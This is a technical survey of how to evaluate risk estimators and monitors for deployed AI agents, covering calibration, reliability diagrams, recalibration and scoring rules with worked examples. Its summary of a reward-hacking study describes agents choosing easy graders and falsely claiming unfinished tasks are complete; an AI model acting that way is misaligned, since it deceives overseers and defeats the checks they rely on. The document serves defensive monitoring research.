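# Evaluating risk estimators for deployed AI systems: calibration, warning lead time and residual harm

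## What a risk estimator predicts and what its evaluation covers

A risk estimator is a procedure that runs alongside an AI system in use and, at each moment, estimates the probability or expected size of future harm from the record of what the system has done so far. Aerospace and nuclear engineers do something similar in probabilistic risk assessment, where they map out what can go wrong in an aircraft or a plant and assign a probability to each possibility. AI systems are harder to assess because an audit before release describes the system only as it was that day, and its data, tools and users, and often the model, change afterwards. Many of these systems are now agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out a task over many steps by calling tools and acting on the results. A *run* is one attempt at a task from start to end, and it can go wrong even after many successful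 steps.

Evaluating a risk estimator means checking whether its probabilities are right, whether its warnings come in time, whether anyone prevents harm as a result, and how much harm remains. The evaluator first has to know what the estimate refers to, and published estimators differ on this much more than their shared use of the word "risk" suggests.

### Four choices behind every estimate

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how large it would be. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a framework for estimating and regulating the risk of AI systems after release. They follow the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in taking likelihood and magnitude together, and write risk as an expected value:

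R = Σ L(ω) p(ω)

Here ω is a possible outcome, p(ω) is its probability and L(ω) is the size of the harm it causes. A 1% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $1 million both give R = $10. Many estimators leave out L and report only the probability of some event, so minor and ruinous instances of that event count the same.

Neither form can be interpreted until four things are fixed. One is the *harm event*, the outcome being predicted, which must be defined so that an independent observer can tell whether it happened. The definition can greatly change how often the event occurs. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, studied agents in a text-based game to which they had added opportunities to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that an unfinished task was complete. They labelled each next action twice. The broad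 label covered any invalid, regressive or otherwise undesirable action, and the narrow one covered only explicit cheating. For agents built on the Qwen model, their figures imply that the broad event followed about 53% of steps and the narrow one about 2.5%. For these agents, a predicted next-step risk of 10% would be about a fifth of the average rate under the broad definition but four times the average under the narrow one.

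The *horizon* is how much time or how many steps ahead the estimate covers. A longer horizon cannot lower the probability of a given event, because it includes the shorter one. A 5% risk over the next three steps is therefore a different situation from a 5% risk over the rest of a long run.

A risk estimate also depends on its *unit*, which may be one action, one run or a whole deployment. If each run carries a 0.2% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harm over 1,000 independent runs is 1 − 0.998^1000, or about 86%. Both figures are correct, and a vendor and a regulator may well prefer to quote different ones.

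Finally, the estimate assumes either that somebody will intervene or that nobody will. The probability of harm if nobody intervenes is the *untreated risk*. *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this distinction with two event trees for an image-recognition network. The first branches on whether the input differs in kind from the training data, and then on whether the network gets it right. The second adds a branch for a detector that flags unusual inputs and switches on a fail-safe, sometimes needlessly and with drawbacks of its own. The two trees give different risks for the same network. When interventions succeed, they prevent harm that the untreated risk includes, so an accurate estimate of untreated risk will look too high when it is later checked against recorded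 outcomes.

### A deployment of 100,000 runs

This invented example fixes all four choices. A company lets an agent carry out 100,000 tasks. The harm event is the agent deleting customer records without permission, which anyone with access to the logs can confirm. The unit is the run, the horizon is the end of the run, and the figures are for runs in which nobody intervenes. Harm occurs in 200 runs, an untreated risk of 0.2%. A monitor raises an alarm on 160 of those runs and on 1,996 of the 99,800 harmless ones.

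| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would end in harm | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Harmless | 1,996 | 97,804 | 99,800 |
| Total | 2,156 | 97,844 | 100,000 |

The monitor's *recall*, the share of harmful runs that raise an alarm at any time, is 160/200, or 80%. Its *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless runs that raise one, is 1,996/99,800, or 2%.

### Scores, probabilities and alarms

Many monitors output a number between 0 and 1 that is not the probability of anything an operator cares about. One example is the activation score that Wilhelm and Kao used. They fine-tuned language models on harmless data, on examples of reward hacking (earning a high score by a route that defeats the purpose of the task), or on mixtures of the two. They then trained a small classifier to distinguish harmless from reward-hacking fine-tuning by a model's internal activations. A high activation score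 therefore means that the computation resembles that of a model trained to cheat, but the next action may not be a cheat, since the situation may offer no opportunity for one. The Qwen model with the highest average score was trained only on reward hacking, while explicit cheating was most frequent in a model trained on a mixture.

Wilhelm and Kao fitted a logistic regression to convert the score into a risk. It combines the score with the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities, which measures how uncertain the choice of word is, and with facts about the agent's situation, such as its previous action and whether the game currently offers a way to cheat. The output is an estimated probability that the next action will be a risky one. They call the method "context-calibrated", but they evaluated its predictions only with measures of how well the monitor ranks steps. A monitor can rank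 steps perfectly even if every probability it outputs is ten times too high.

Yes-or-no verdicts need conversion as well. The monitor in the invented deployment flags 2.156% of runs, more than ten times the true frequency of harm. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues correct such counts with a formula known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

estimated frequency = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

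For the example this gives (0.02156 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.002, which is the true 0.2%. The correction is only as accurate as the rates used in it, and when harms are this rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate changes the result substantially. An operator who put that rate at 1.9% would get 0.33% from the same alarms, and one who put it at 2.1% would get 0.07%. The corrected figure also describes the whole population of runs, so it doesn't help an operator decide which runs to stop.

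An estimator is also separate from the threshold and the response that people attach to it. The estimator outputs a number at every step. The operator fixes a threshold in advance, and the first number to cross it triggers an *alarm*. The alarm leads to a response, such as pausing the run or calling a person. Without changing the estimator, the company could lower its threshold and perhaps catch more than 160 of the harmful runs, but it would also get more false alarms. Recall and false-alarm rate therefore depend on both the estimator and the threshold, so a difference in recall alone between two monitors may only reflect how many false alarms their operators tolerate.

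### What current estimators output

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that an agent's run will end in failure within H further steps, where H can be as short as three or unlimited. Failure means that a benchmark's checker rejected the run, which is not the same as harm. In 21 of 265 retail customer-service runs that the checker had passed, the researchers found that the agent had broken rules for using its tools.

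Wilhelm and Kao's estimator predicts only one action ahead, so it scores immediate hazard. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) estimate the running average of a deployed model's loss to date. They use a few true labels and many synthetic ones, and correct for the bias of the synthetic labels. Because this average summarizes a whole stream of past predictions, it can show that a model has deteriorated but not which case will go wrong next.

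Other estimators output a belief, which is a probability distribution over causes that can't be observed directly. According to Banerjee and Raju's summary, Dixon's *Belief at Risk* (2026) uses a language model to update probabilities over the hidden regimes in which an agent might be operating, and derives a measure of extreme losses from those probabilities.

| Estimator | Event | Horizon | Unit | Interventions |
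|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | checker fails the run | H further steps, or the rest of the run | run | none modelled |
| Wilhelm and Kao | undesirable or cheating action | next action | action | none modelled |
| Zhang and colleagues | the model's loss | up to the present | stream of predictions | none modelled |
| Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues | wrong prediction, with an optional cost | a chosen stretch of time | stream of inputs | two versions, with and without a fail-safe |

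### CENTRY: hidden states, ratings and responses

CENTRY, by Banerjee and Raju, is an estimator of hidden causes whose design also includes the response to its estimates. It treats the monitored system as a black box and infers four hidden states from the system's inputs and actions alone. One state changes quickly and describes the current interaction, while the other three change slowly and represent the riskiness of the system's datasets, hardware and model. Each slow state has a bell-shaped probability distribution, which the estimator updates after every interaction and condenses into a rating between 0 and 1. Each component also has a threshold corresponding to its "risk budget", the most risk it may contribute. A separate policy uses the ratings to choose a regulatory action, such as cutting off a dubious data source, limiting computing power, switching to a safer model or requiring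 human approval.

Banerjee and Raju's worked example is an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines. A clinician asks about taking two drugs together, and the assistant replies with complete confidence, without citing a source or suggesting review. CENTRY's predictive model had given replies of that kind a probability of 4%. The reply's "Surprise", the negative natural logarithm of that probability, is therefore 3.22, which is above the cut-off of 2.5. Exceeding the cut-off only calls for a closer look. Banerjee and Raju stress that Surprise is not a risk label, because an unexpected reply may be harmless and a harmful reply may be typical.

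The response depends on the ratings. The dataset rating is the probability that the dataset's state is above zero. The state's distribution is centred on 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so the rating is 0.977, well above its threshold of 0.3. The hardware and model ratings, 0.011 and 0.036, are below their thresholds of 0.2. Because the dataset rating exceeds 0.90, the policy applies its strictest measure, which disables the low-quality source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give a confident answer. This measure lowers the predicted dataset rating to about 0.02.

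The figure 0.977 is the probability that a hidden variable exceeds zero, not that a patient comes to harm. Nobody can observe that variable, and only a comparison with real outcomes could show how it relates to patient injuries. CENTRY also contains the probability that a component's true risk will exceed its budget k steps ahead under a given intervention policy. This is closer to a forecast because it has a time horizon and an explicit assumption about who intervenes, but hardly anybody could directly observe whether the true risk had exceeded the budget.

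Since the hidden states are out of sight, Banerjee and Raju propose to evaluate CENTRY at four levels:

1. Prediction: does the model predict the system's inputs and actions in interactions held back from training?
2. Controlled changes: when a tester deliberately degrades one component, does its rating respond while the others hold still?
3. Continual estimation: how long does detection take, how frequent are false alarms, and how well do the ratings recover after a passing disturbance?
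4. Regulation: compared with no regulation and with other policies, how often and for how long do risks exceed their budgets, and at what cost?

In the last of these, the loop can appear to reduce risk by lowering its own ratings if those ratings are the evidence that risk fell. Independently audited outcomes would reveal this, and Banerjee and Raju recommend checking the predicted probabilities against such outcomes where they are available.

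They also derive a bound on the expected time from onset to containment:

expected time ≤ Δ/c + E[V]/(αη − ε)

The term Δ/c covers detection. Δ is the distance from the estimated state at onset to the level at which the hidden state will settle, and c is a guaranteed average speed at which the estimate approaches that level. The other term covers the response. V measures how far the ratings are above their thresholds at detection, and regulation reduces that excess by an average of at least αη − ε per step until it is within a tolerance η. Separating the two terms is useful because slow detection and weak response need different fixes.

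The bound has two limitations. First, Banerjee and Raju count from when risk begins to rise, but a warning should be judged against the *onset* of harm, the first moment at which the harm event is under way. Suppose an agent's risk starts rising at step 10, the monitor detects this at step 14, and the ratings are back within tolerance at step 20. If the agent deleted the customer records at step 17, containment may have met the bound and still come three steps too late. Second, the result behind the detection term assumes that the estimator is given the hidden state's new drift as soon as it changes, which is a large part of what a real detector would have to determine.

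No experiment has yet tested CENTRY. Banerjee and Raju list validation on large systems and benchmark data as future work, and the numbers in their medical example are illustrative. Their theorems hold under assumptions that would have to be checked for each deployment.

### From estimate to remaining harm

An estimate leads to an alarm, and the alarm leads to an intervention. *Residual harm* is the harm that still occurs with the estimator and interventions in place, including any harm the interventions cause. Each step depends on something the previous step did not involve, so a good result at one step does not guarantee a good result at the next.

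An estimator that output 0.2% for every run in the invented deployment would be right on average but useless for raising alarms, since any threshold would flag either all the runs or none. Real monitors can also do well on one measure and worse on another, though the mismatch is milder. On the narrow cheating label, Wilhelm and Kao found that activation and entropy together beat activation alone on the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarizes ranking performance over all thresholds (0.156 against 0.134). But when they flagged only the riskiest 20% of steps, activation alone caught more of the steps that led to cheating (67.9% against 61.4%). That gap is only about a dozen of the 184 such steps in the data, so it is weak evidence about which monitor is better. The reversal does show that an operator who can review only a fifth of the steps cannot pick a monitor from the ranking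 measure.

An alarm does not prevent harm unless someone acts on it effectively. The 160 alarms on harmful runs are opportunities to intervene, mixed in with 1,996 false alarms, and recall is 80% whether or not anyone acts on them. Accurate prediction doesn't show that an intervention works, so the intervention needs its own test. Wilhelm and Kao ran one by subtracting the direction associated with reward hacking from a model's activations while it generated text. Reward hacking fell in some of the models trained on mixtures, though they present the result as a probe, not a complete remedy.

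Even a flawless intervention would affect only runs that raise an alarm. In the invented deployment, it would not prevent harm from the 40 harmful runs that the monitor missed, and it could cause damage by interrupting some of the 1,996 harmless runs that raised an alarm.

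## Calibration: whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies

A single run can rarely prove a probability wrong. If a monitor puts the risk at 5% and the agent then deletes the records, the run may have been one of the five in a hundred where harm was expected. An evaluator therefore has to collect many estimates and check their *calibration*, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often harm followed.

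The usual definition of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) considers, within a long sequence of forecasts, the days on which the forecaster put the chance of rain close to some value, say 30%. The forecaster is well calibrated if it rained on 30% of those days and the same holds at every other value. The definition does not require a "true" probability of rain for each day, which nobody could observe. This makes it suitable for AI agents too, since no two runs are quite alike.

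Suppose the monitor in the invented deployment of 100,000 runs gives each run one of four estimates and raises an alarm for any estimate above 2%. In this example, nobody acts on the alarms, because a stopped run would have no outcome to compare with its estimate.

| Estimated risk | Runs | Harms implied by the estimate | Harms recorded | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90,000 | 9 | 18 | 0.02% |
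| 0.5% | 7,844 | 39 | 22 | 0.28% |
| 5% | 1,756 | 88 | 60 | 3.4% |
| 16% | 400 | 64 | 100 | 25% |
| All runs | 100,000 | 200 | 200 | 0.2% |

### Grades of calibration

This monitor's estimates imply 200 harms and 200 occurred, so they are correct on average. But the estimates are wrong at all four values, and too low by a third for the runs with the highest estimated risk.

Dawid's definition is stricter and requires agreement *at each stated probability*. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) calls this "moderate calibration", following a hierarchy by Van Calster and colleagues. The company could achieve it by replacing the four estimates with the four observed frequencies, so that the riskiest 400 runs get 25% instead of 16%.

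Even then, the estimates could be badly wrong within subgroups, such as runs that use a particular tool. Suppose that 200 of those 400 runs use a bulk-editing tool and that 90 of these end in harm, compared with 10 of the other 200. The 25% estimate is right for all 400 runs together, but the risk is 45% with the tool and 5% without it. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, describes a particularly dangerous case in which such errors cancel out because a model is overconfident where it reports little uncertainty and underconfident where it reports a lot.

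Dawid gives a theoretical reason to care about subgroups. He proves that a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability must expect to be calibrated on any infinite sequence of days, as long as each day is selected using only what was known beforehand. An evaluator may therefore select runs by tool, user or task type, or by what happened in the previous run, but not by whether harm occurred.

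The constant estimate of 0.2% also fails on such selections. It is useless for raising alarms, although it is perfectly calibrated at the only probability it outputs. Dawid's example is a forecaster who always quotes the long-run frequency of rain. If rain tends to follow rain, this forecast will be too low on days after a wet day. Likewise, the constant 0.2% is far too low for runs that use the bulk-editing tool.

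No evaluator can check every subgroup. Valentin points out that a finite sample cannot test the strictest grade of calibration, in which the estimate equals the true probability for each individual input. Checking many subgroups also produces failures by chance. With ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of rejecting a good estimator, the chance of at least one false rejection is about 40%. The usual remedy is to choose the subgroups in advance and divide the 5% by their number, but the stricter threshold misses more real errors.

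### Reliability diagrams

A *reliability diagram* plots observed frequency against estimated probability. For a calibrated estimator, the points lie on or near the diagonal. The estimator understates the risk where points lie above the diagonal and overstates it where they lie below.

With only four distinct estimates, the evaluator plots four points. But most estimators output a continuous number, so nearly every run has its own value. Evaluators traditionally handle this by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into bins, usually ten of equal width, and plotting each bin's observed frequency against its average estimate.

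A reliability diagram can depend heavily on the choice of bins. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) examined 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger. For one forecasting method, they drew the diagram from the same data with nine, ten and eleven equal bins, and the results differed drastically.

Their alternative lets the data determine the bins through *isotonic regression*, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the estimate rises. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes it as follows:

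1. Sort the cases by estimate and treat each as a group of its own, with an average of 1 if harm occurred and 0 if it did not.
2. Wherever a group's average is higher than that of the next group, merge the two and take their joint average.
3. Repeat until the averages never fall from one group to the next.

Here is the result for eight invented cases:

| Estimate | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
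|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fitted value | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The case at 0.20 ended in harm and the next two did not, so the algorithm merges all three into a group with a harm rate of one third. Each merged group appears in the diagram as a horizontal segment. At Niamey, the European weather centre's forecasts between about 40% and 81% formed one such segment, and it rained on 48% of those days. A forecast of 80% was therefore much too high, and within that range the chance of rain did not detectably rise with the forecast.

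Some scatter around the diagonal is due to chance. Dimitriadis and colleagues show how much to expect by adding consistency bands. They simulate outcomes many times as if the estimates were right, redraw the curve each time and mark the range that covers 90% of the results. A curve inside the band gives no good evidence of miscalibration. This method requires cases to be independent or at least exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Agent runs can easily violate this requirement, since one faulty tool may spoil hundreds of runs in the same week. The bands will then usually be too narrow.

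*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) extends the same construction to means and other summaries of an outcome, so it also works for estimators that output an expected loss instead of a probability. For a calibrated estimator, runs with an estimated loss of $10 should lose $10 on average.

### Expected calibration error

Researchers usually condense the diagram into one number, the *expected calibration error* or ECE:

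ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) × |f_b − p_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b, N is the total number of cases, f_b is the observed frequency in the bin and p_b is its average estimate. The ECE is the average gap between estimate and frequency, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. For the deployment above, with one bin per estimate, the gaps amount to 9, 17, 28 and 36 harms. Their sum, 90, divided by 100,000 runs gives an ECE of 0.0009.

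The ECE also depends on the choice of bins here. Ten bins of equal width put the three lowest estimates together, so their errors partly cancel and the ECE drops to 0.0007. With a single bin it is zero, because the monitor's estimates are right on average. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that such choices can even change which method appears better calibrated.

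The ECE also has an upward bias in small samples. Suppose ten runs each have a true risk of 25% and the estimator gives 25% for each. The number of harms must be a whole number, so the observed frequency can be 20% or 30% but never 25%. The formula takes the absolute value of each bin's gap, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel across bins, and chance alone produces a positive error for a perfect estimator.

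Smooth calibration measures don't need bins, but they are still biased upward. The integrated calibration index, for example, fits a smooth curve through the outcomes and averages its distance from the diagonal. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* explains that the true index of a fully calibrated model is zero, but the estimate is always positive because chance moves the fitted curve off the diagonal. The paper proposes corrections that work with any smoother that supplies the local error and its variance. Dimitriadis and colleagues instead take a proper score, such as the Brier score (the mean squared difference between probability and outcome), and measure how much it improves when the isotonic values replace the original estimates. This method also requires no choice of bins, but chance inflates the measured improvement because it can never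 be negative.

Worse, when harms are rare, an ECE can look excellent simply because nearly all the estimates are close to zero. The monitor above has an ECE of 0.0009, although its estimates are off by a factor of about 1.5 to 2 at every level. An estimator that gave 0% for every run would miss every harm and still have an ECE of only 0.002, the base rate. The formula divides every gap by all 100,000 runs, so the largest of the four, a shortfall of 36 harms among the 400 most dangerous runs, adds only 0.00036. The ratio of recorded to implied harms is more informative. It is 2.0, 0.56, 0.68 and 1.56 for the four levels, which shows the size and direction of each error.

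### Platt scaling and isotonic regression as repairs

*Recalibration* adjusts an estimator's output after training, using labelled cases that the estimator has not seen. *Platt scaling* assumes that the correction has a particular shape. The evaluator takes the raw score s, often a log-odds (the natural logarithm of the probability divided by its complement), and fits two numbers a and b in

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

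so that the resulting probabilities make the recorded outcomes as likely as possible. From then on, every new score goes through the same formula. With a = 0.5 and b = −1, for example, a raw probability of 88% has a log-odds of 2, which the formula turns into 0, or 50%. A raw probability of 12% has a log-odds of −2 and stays where it is. As long as a is positive, the order of the runs does not change.

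Isotonic regression can do the same job. The evaluator runs the algorithm described above on the labelled cases and uses the fitted curve to convert scores into calibrated probabilities. This can correct an error of almost any shape, provided that higher scores still mean higher risk, but it needs more data than Platt scaling. In the eight-case example, it converted a score of 0.90 into a 100% probability of harm based on a single case. Platt scaling fits only two numbers, so it is more stable on small samples, but it cannot correct errors that don't fit its curve.

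Neither method adds information about the runs. Dawid warns that a forecaster who corrects the calibration curve may still be miscalibrated on other selections of days. If the original score ignores which tool the agent uses, recalibrating it on all runs together still assigns 25% to both the runs with a 45% risk and those with a 5% risk.

### NEXUS: a large improvement on a small test set

Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) recalibrated *NEXUS*, a monitor that inspects an agent's plan before any tool runs. It combines fixed rules, a search for credentials and sensitive paths in the tool inputs, and a logistic regression that estimates the probability that the plan is unsafe. The regression uses nine features, such as the plan's length and whether any step is irreversible. On a synthetic benchmark of 428 plans, the raw probabilities had an ECE of 0.085 over 15 bins. Platt scaling reduced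 it to 0.013 and isotonic regression to 0.012. Hossain and colleagues deployed Platt scaling, partly because they had only 60 plans on which to fit the correction.

The size of the test set is not entirely clear. Hossain and colleagues describe a 70/15/15 split, which would leave about 64 plans for testing, but their tables use 128, and the notes to the released data describe a split into 300 and 128. Those two parts make up all 428 plans, so the 63 plans they say they used to choose the alarm thresholds must overlap with one of them.

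A test set of 64 plans could show very little about whether individual probabilities are accurate. If the plans were spread evenly over 15 bins, each bin would hold about four, and four plans can only give an observed frequency of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Even if ten plans were each given a 90% probability of being unsafe and nine turned out to be unsafe, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%. Doubling the test set to 128 plans would narrow such ranges by only about 30%.

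An ECE of 0.013 is also roughly the smallest that perfectly calibrated probabilities would give on average with this data. With 128 plans and a Brier score of 0.041 after Platt scaling, chance alone would separate the average estimate from the overall frequency by about 0.8 × √(0.041/128) = 0.014, where 0.8 is the average size of a normally distributed error in standard deviations. The ECE cannot be smaller than that separation. With 64 plans, the separation would be about 0.020. The test therefore found no miscalibration, but it doesn't show that the true error is 1.3 percentage points. By a similar calculation, chance would give perfectly calibrated raw scores an average ECE of at most about 0.06, so the raw error of 0.085 was probably real and Platt scaling probably helped. The factor by which it reduced the error is much less certain, and the difference between 0.013 and 0.012 is noise.

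Hossain and colleagues generated nearly all of the plans from templates, so the test plans probably resemble the training plans more than real plans would. They regard results on such data as upper bounds on deployment performance.

When exactly one critical rule fires, NEXUS blocks the plan if its risk is at least 0.75 and otherwise asks the user to confirm. With Platt-scaled probabilities, this threshold moved 35 test plans from confirmation to blocking, all of them correctly. But Platt scaling preserves the order of the plans, so the raw score with an adjusted threshold would have moved the same 35. The share of unsafe plans caught stayed at 94.2% for every threshold tried, because the rules determine which plans are caught. Calibration helps the person setting the threshold understand what 0.75 means, but this benchmark doesn't show a safety benefit beyond that.

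### When the base rate changes

Of the 128 test plans, 103 were unsafe. Hardly any company would keep an agent running if 80% of its plans were unsafe, so the scorer's probabilities would need adjusting before use even if they were perfect on the benchmark. If safe and unsafe plans each keep their typical features and only the proportions change, the correction follows from Bayes' theorem:

new odds = old odds × (new base odds / old base odds)

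The odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. The base odds are 103/25, or 4.12, on the benchmark and about 0.002 in a deployment where 0.2% of plans are unsafe. A plan with a 99% probability of harm on the benchmark would have a 4.6% probability in that deployment, and one at the 75% blocking threshold would have 0.15%. A score of 75% is below the benchmark's average, so it is weak evidence that a plan is safe.

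The correction does not change the order of the plans, so the operator could not tell from a ranking measure that it was needed. The operator needs the new base rate to apply the correction, and can estimate it from alarm counts with the Rogan–Gladen formula if the monitor's recall and false-alarm rate have not changed. If the kind of harm changes, for instance because attackers find a new method, the correction no longer applies and the operator needs new labelled runs.

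Such a mismatch may have caused some of the error that Platt scaling removed in NEXUS. Hossain and colleagues trained the released scorer with a setting that gives safe and unsafe plans equal total weight, as if each made up half of the data. That would push the raw probabilities too low on a benchmark where four plans in five are unsafe.

### Right at every step, wrong for the run

An estimator can be calibrated for each action and still mislead an operator about the whole run. Lin and colleagues prove this with a two-step task that succeeds only if both steps do, where a single coin flip determines both outcomes. If both steps succeed on heads, each succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 50% per step is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two gives 25% for the run, but the run actually succeeds 50% of the time. If one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, 50% per step is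 still calibrated and the product is still 25%, but the run never succeeds.

When harms are rare, combining step risks as though the steps were independent can overstate the risk of a run many times over but can understate it only slightly. Suppose a run has 20 steps, each with a calibrated 1% risk. If the steps are independent, the risk for the run is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. If no run ever contains more than one harmful step, the risk is 20%. But if the harmful steps all fall in the same 1% of runs, because some tasks are dangerous throughout, the risk is only 1%.

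Lin and colleagues' proof assumes that a failed step can't be repaired, but many agents retry failed calls, which further weakens the link between step failures and run failures. It is safer to estimate the risk of the run directly and compare it with how the run ended. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) does this using features of the agent's whole record, whereas earlier methods typically used only the final action. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent to state at every step how confident it was that the whole task would succeed, and rewarded it according to the outcome. In a text-based household simulation, the ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. This is a big improvement, but an average gap of around ten percentage points would still be far larger than a risk of 0.2%.

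### One-sided calibration

Ordinary calibration treats overestimates and underestimates of risk as equally bad. *One-sided calibration* penalizes only underestimates. Valentin argues for using it in safety-critical systems. For example, a robot that is too sure of its position near a cliff may drive over the edge, while one that is too unsure only keeps a wider margin. His tests therefore reject a forecaster whose prediction intervals are too narrow but accept one whose intervals are too wide.

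His forecasts concern continuous quantities such as position, and his main one-sided test doesn't carry over to harm probabilities. It almost never detects a forecast that is consistently off in one direction if the intervals are wide enough. A harm probability has no separate interval, and the danger is that it is consistently too low. An evaluator can instead count harms. An estimate of 0.5% implies five harms in 1,000 runs. If the estimate is right, ten or more harms occur only about 3% of the time, so ten harms would be reasonable grounds for rejecting it. This test is weak, however. If the true risk is 1%, double the estimate, fewer than ten harms occur nearly half the time, and the test misses the error.

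With enough data, a calibration test will reject any imperfect estimator, however small its error. Valentin therefore allows a tolerance, typically between 0.01 and 0.05. This would be far too generous for rare harms. If the base rate were 0.002, an estimator that always output zero would pass. It would fail if the tolerance were expressed as a ratio, such as at most 1.5 times as many harms as the estimates imply.

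One-sided calibration is the right demand when the estimate serves as a gate. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) derives an identity that explains why. For all runs whose estimate falls below a threshold,

harm rate = average estimate + average understatement

where understatement is the observed frequency minus the estimate, and is negative if the estimate is too high. If the estimator never understates the risk, the harm rate among the runs allowed through cannot exceed the threshold, however much it overstates. The monitor in the invented deployment does not have this property. If the company let only the runs rated 0.01% proceed unsupervised, their harm rate would be 0.02%, half of it from understatement. An operator who only needs to cap this rate can also test it directly on labelled runs, as the paper recommends, without requiring calibrated estimates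 at all.

Understatement is easy to fix if overstatement isn't penalized. Valentin suggests widening the intervals until the test passes, and the company could likewise double all its estimates. The 1,756 runs rated 5% would then be rated 10%, against an observed 3.4%. An estimator that gave every run a risk of 100% would pass every one-sided test, so such a test makes sense only together with a limit on false alarms. It is the wrong test where people use the estimates to divide a fixed amount of attention or to weigh the risk of a run against its value. If reviewers can examine only 500 runs a day, an inflated estimate for one tool takes their time away from a more dangerous one.

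## Scoring rules and the ability to tell risky runs from safe ones

The constant estimate of 0.2% is calibrated but lacks *discrimination*, which means assigning higher estimates to runs that end in harm than to runs that do not. A *scoring rule* measures calibration and discrimination together. It penalizes each estimate based on whether the run ended in harm, and the evaluator averages the penalties over all runs.

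### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Let p be the estimated probability of harm, and let y be 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it does not. The *Brier score* of the estimate is (p − y)². The *logarithmic score* is −ln p if harm occurs and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. A lower score is better in both cases.

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950) proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* to stop forecasters from "playing the system", or announcing something they did not believe to get a better score. His original version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it ranges from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern score.

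A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. It is strictly proper, in the terms of Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, if no other statement does equally well. The proof for the Brier score is short. Suppose harm has probability q and the estimator states p. The penalty is (1 − p)² with probability q and p² otherwise, so

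expected score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the estimate, and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q.

Absolute error, |p − y|, is a plausible penalty that fails this test. Its expected value is q + p(1 − 2q). When the true risk q is below 50%, this grows with the estimate p, so an estimate of zero minimizes it. Tuning a monitor to minimize absolute error would therefore push its estimates towards 0% on every run that is more likely than not to end well.

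The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper, but they differ greatly when harm follows a very low estimate.

| Estimate before a harm | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 9.2 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

The Brier penalty hardly changes among forecasts below 1%. In the invented deployment of 100,000 runs, where 0.2% end in harm, an estimator that always outputs 0% has a Brier score of 0.002000, and one that always outputs the correct base rate scores 0.001996. Their logarithmic scores are infinity and 0.014, respectively.

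The logarithmic score also penalizes understating a small risk more than overstating it by the same amount, which suits a safety monitor. If the true risk is 1%, estimates of 0.01% and 1.99% add the same amount to the expected Brier score, since both are off by 0.99 percentage points. The low estimate adds about twelve times as much to the expected logarithmic score as the high one. However, a single harm after an estimate of zero makes the average logarithmic score infinite, however good the other estimates were. Evaluators usually replace zeros with some tiny number. If harm then occurs, the penalty is 13.8 for a replacement of one in a million and 34.5 for one in a quadrillion, so evaluators should choose the number before they see the results.

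### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A single score doesn't show whether an estimator is badly calibrated or bad at telling risky runs from safe ones. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into parts that measure these two faults separately.

Group the runs by their estimate. Group k contains a share w_k of all runs, its estimate is p_k, and a fraction f_k of its runs end in harm. The algebra of the proof above also works within a group, with f_k in place of q, so the group's average score is (p_k − f_k)² + f_k(1 − f_k). Averaging over the groups gives

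B = Σ w_k (p_k − f_k)² + Σ w_k f_k(1 − f_k)

Let f be the frequency of harm over all runs. Since f is the weighted average of the f_k, the last sum equals f(1 − f) − Σ w_k (f_k − f)². Therefore

B = Σ w_k (p_k − f_k)² − Σ w_k (f_k − f)² + f(1 − f)

or B = reliability − resolution + uncertainty. *Reliability* is the squared calibration error and, despite its name, should be low. *Resolution* measures how far the groups' harm rates lie from the overall rate, and should be high. *Uncertainty* depends only on how common harm is.

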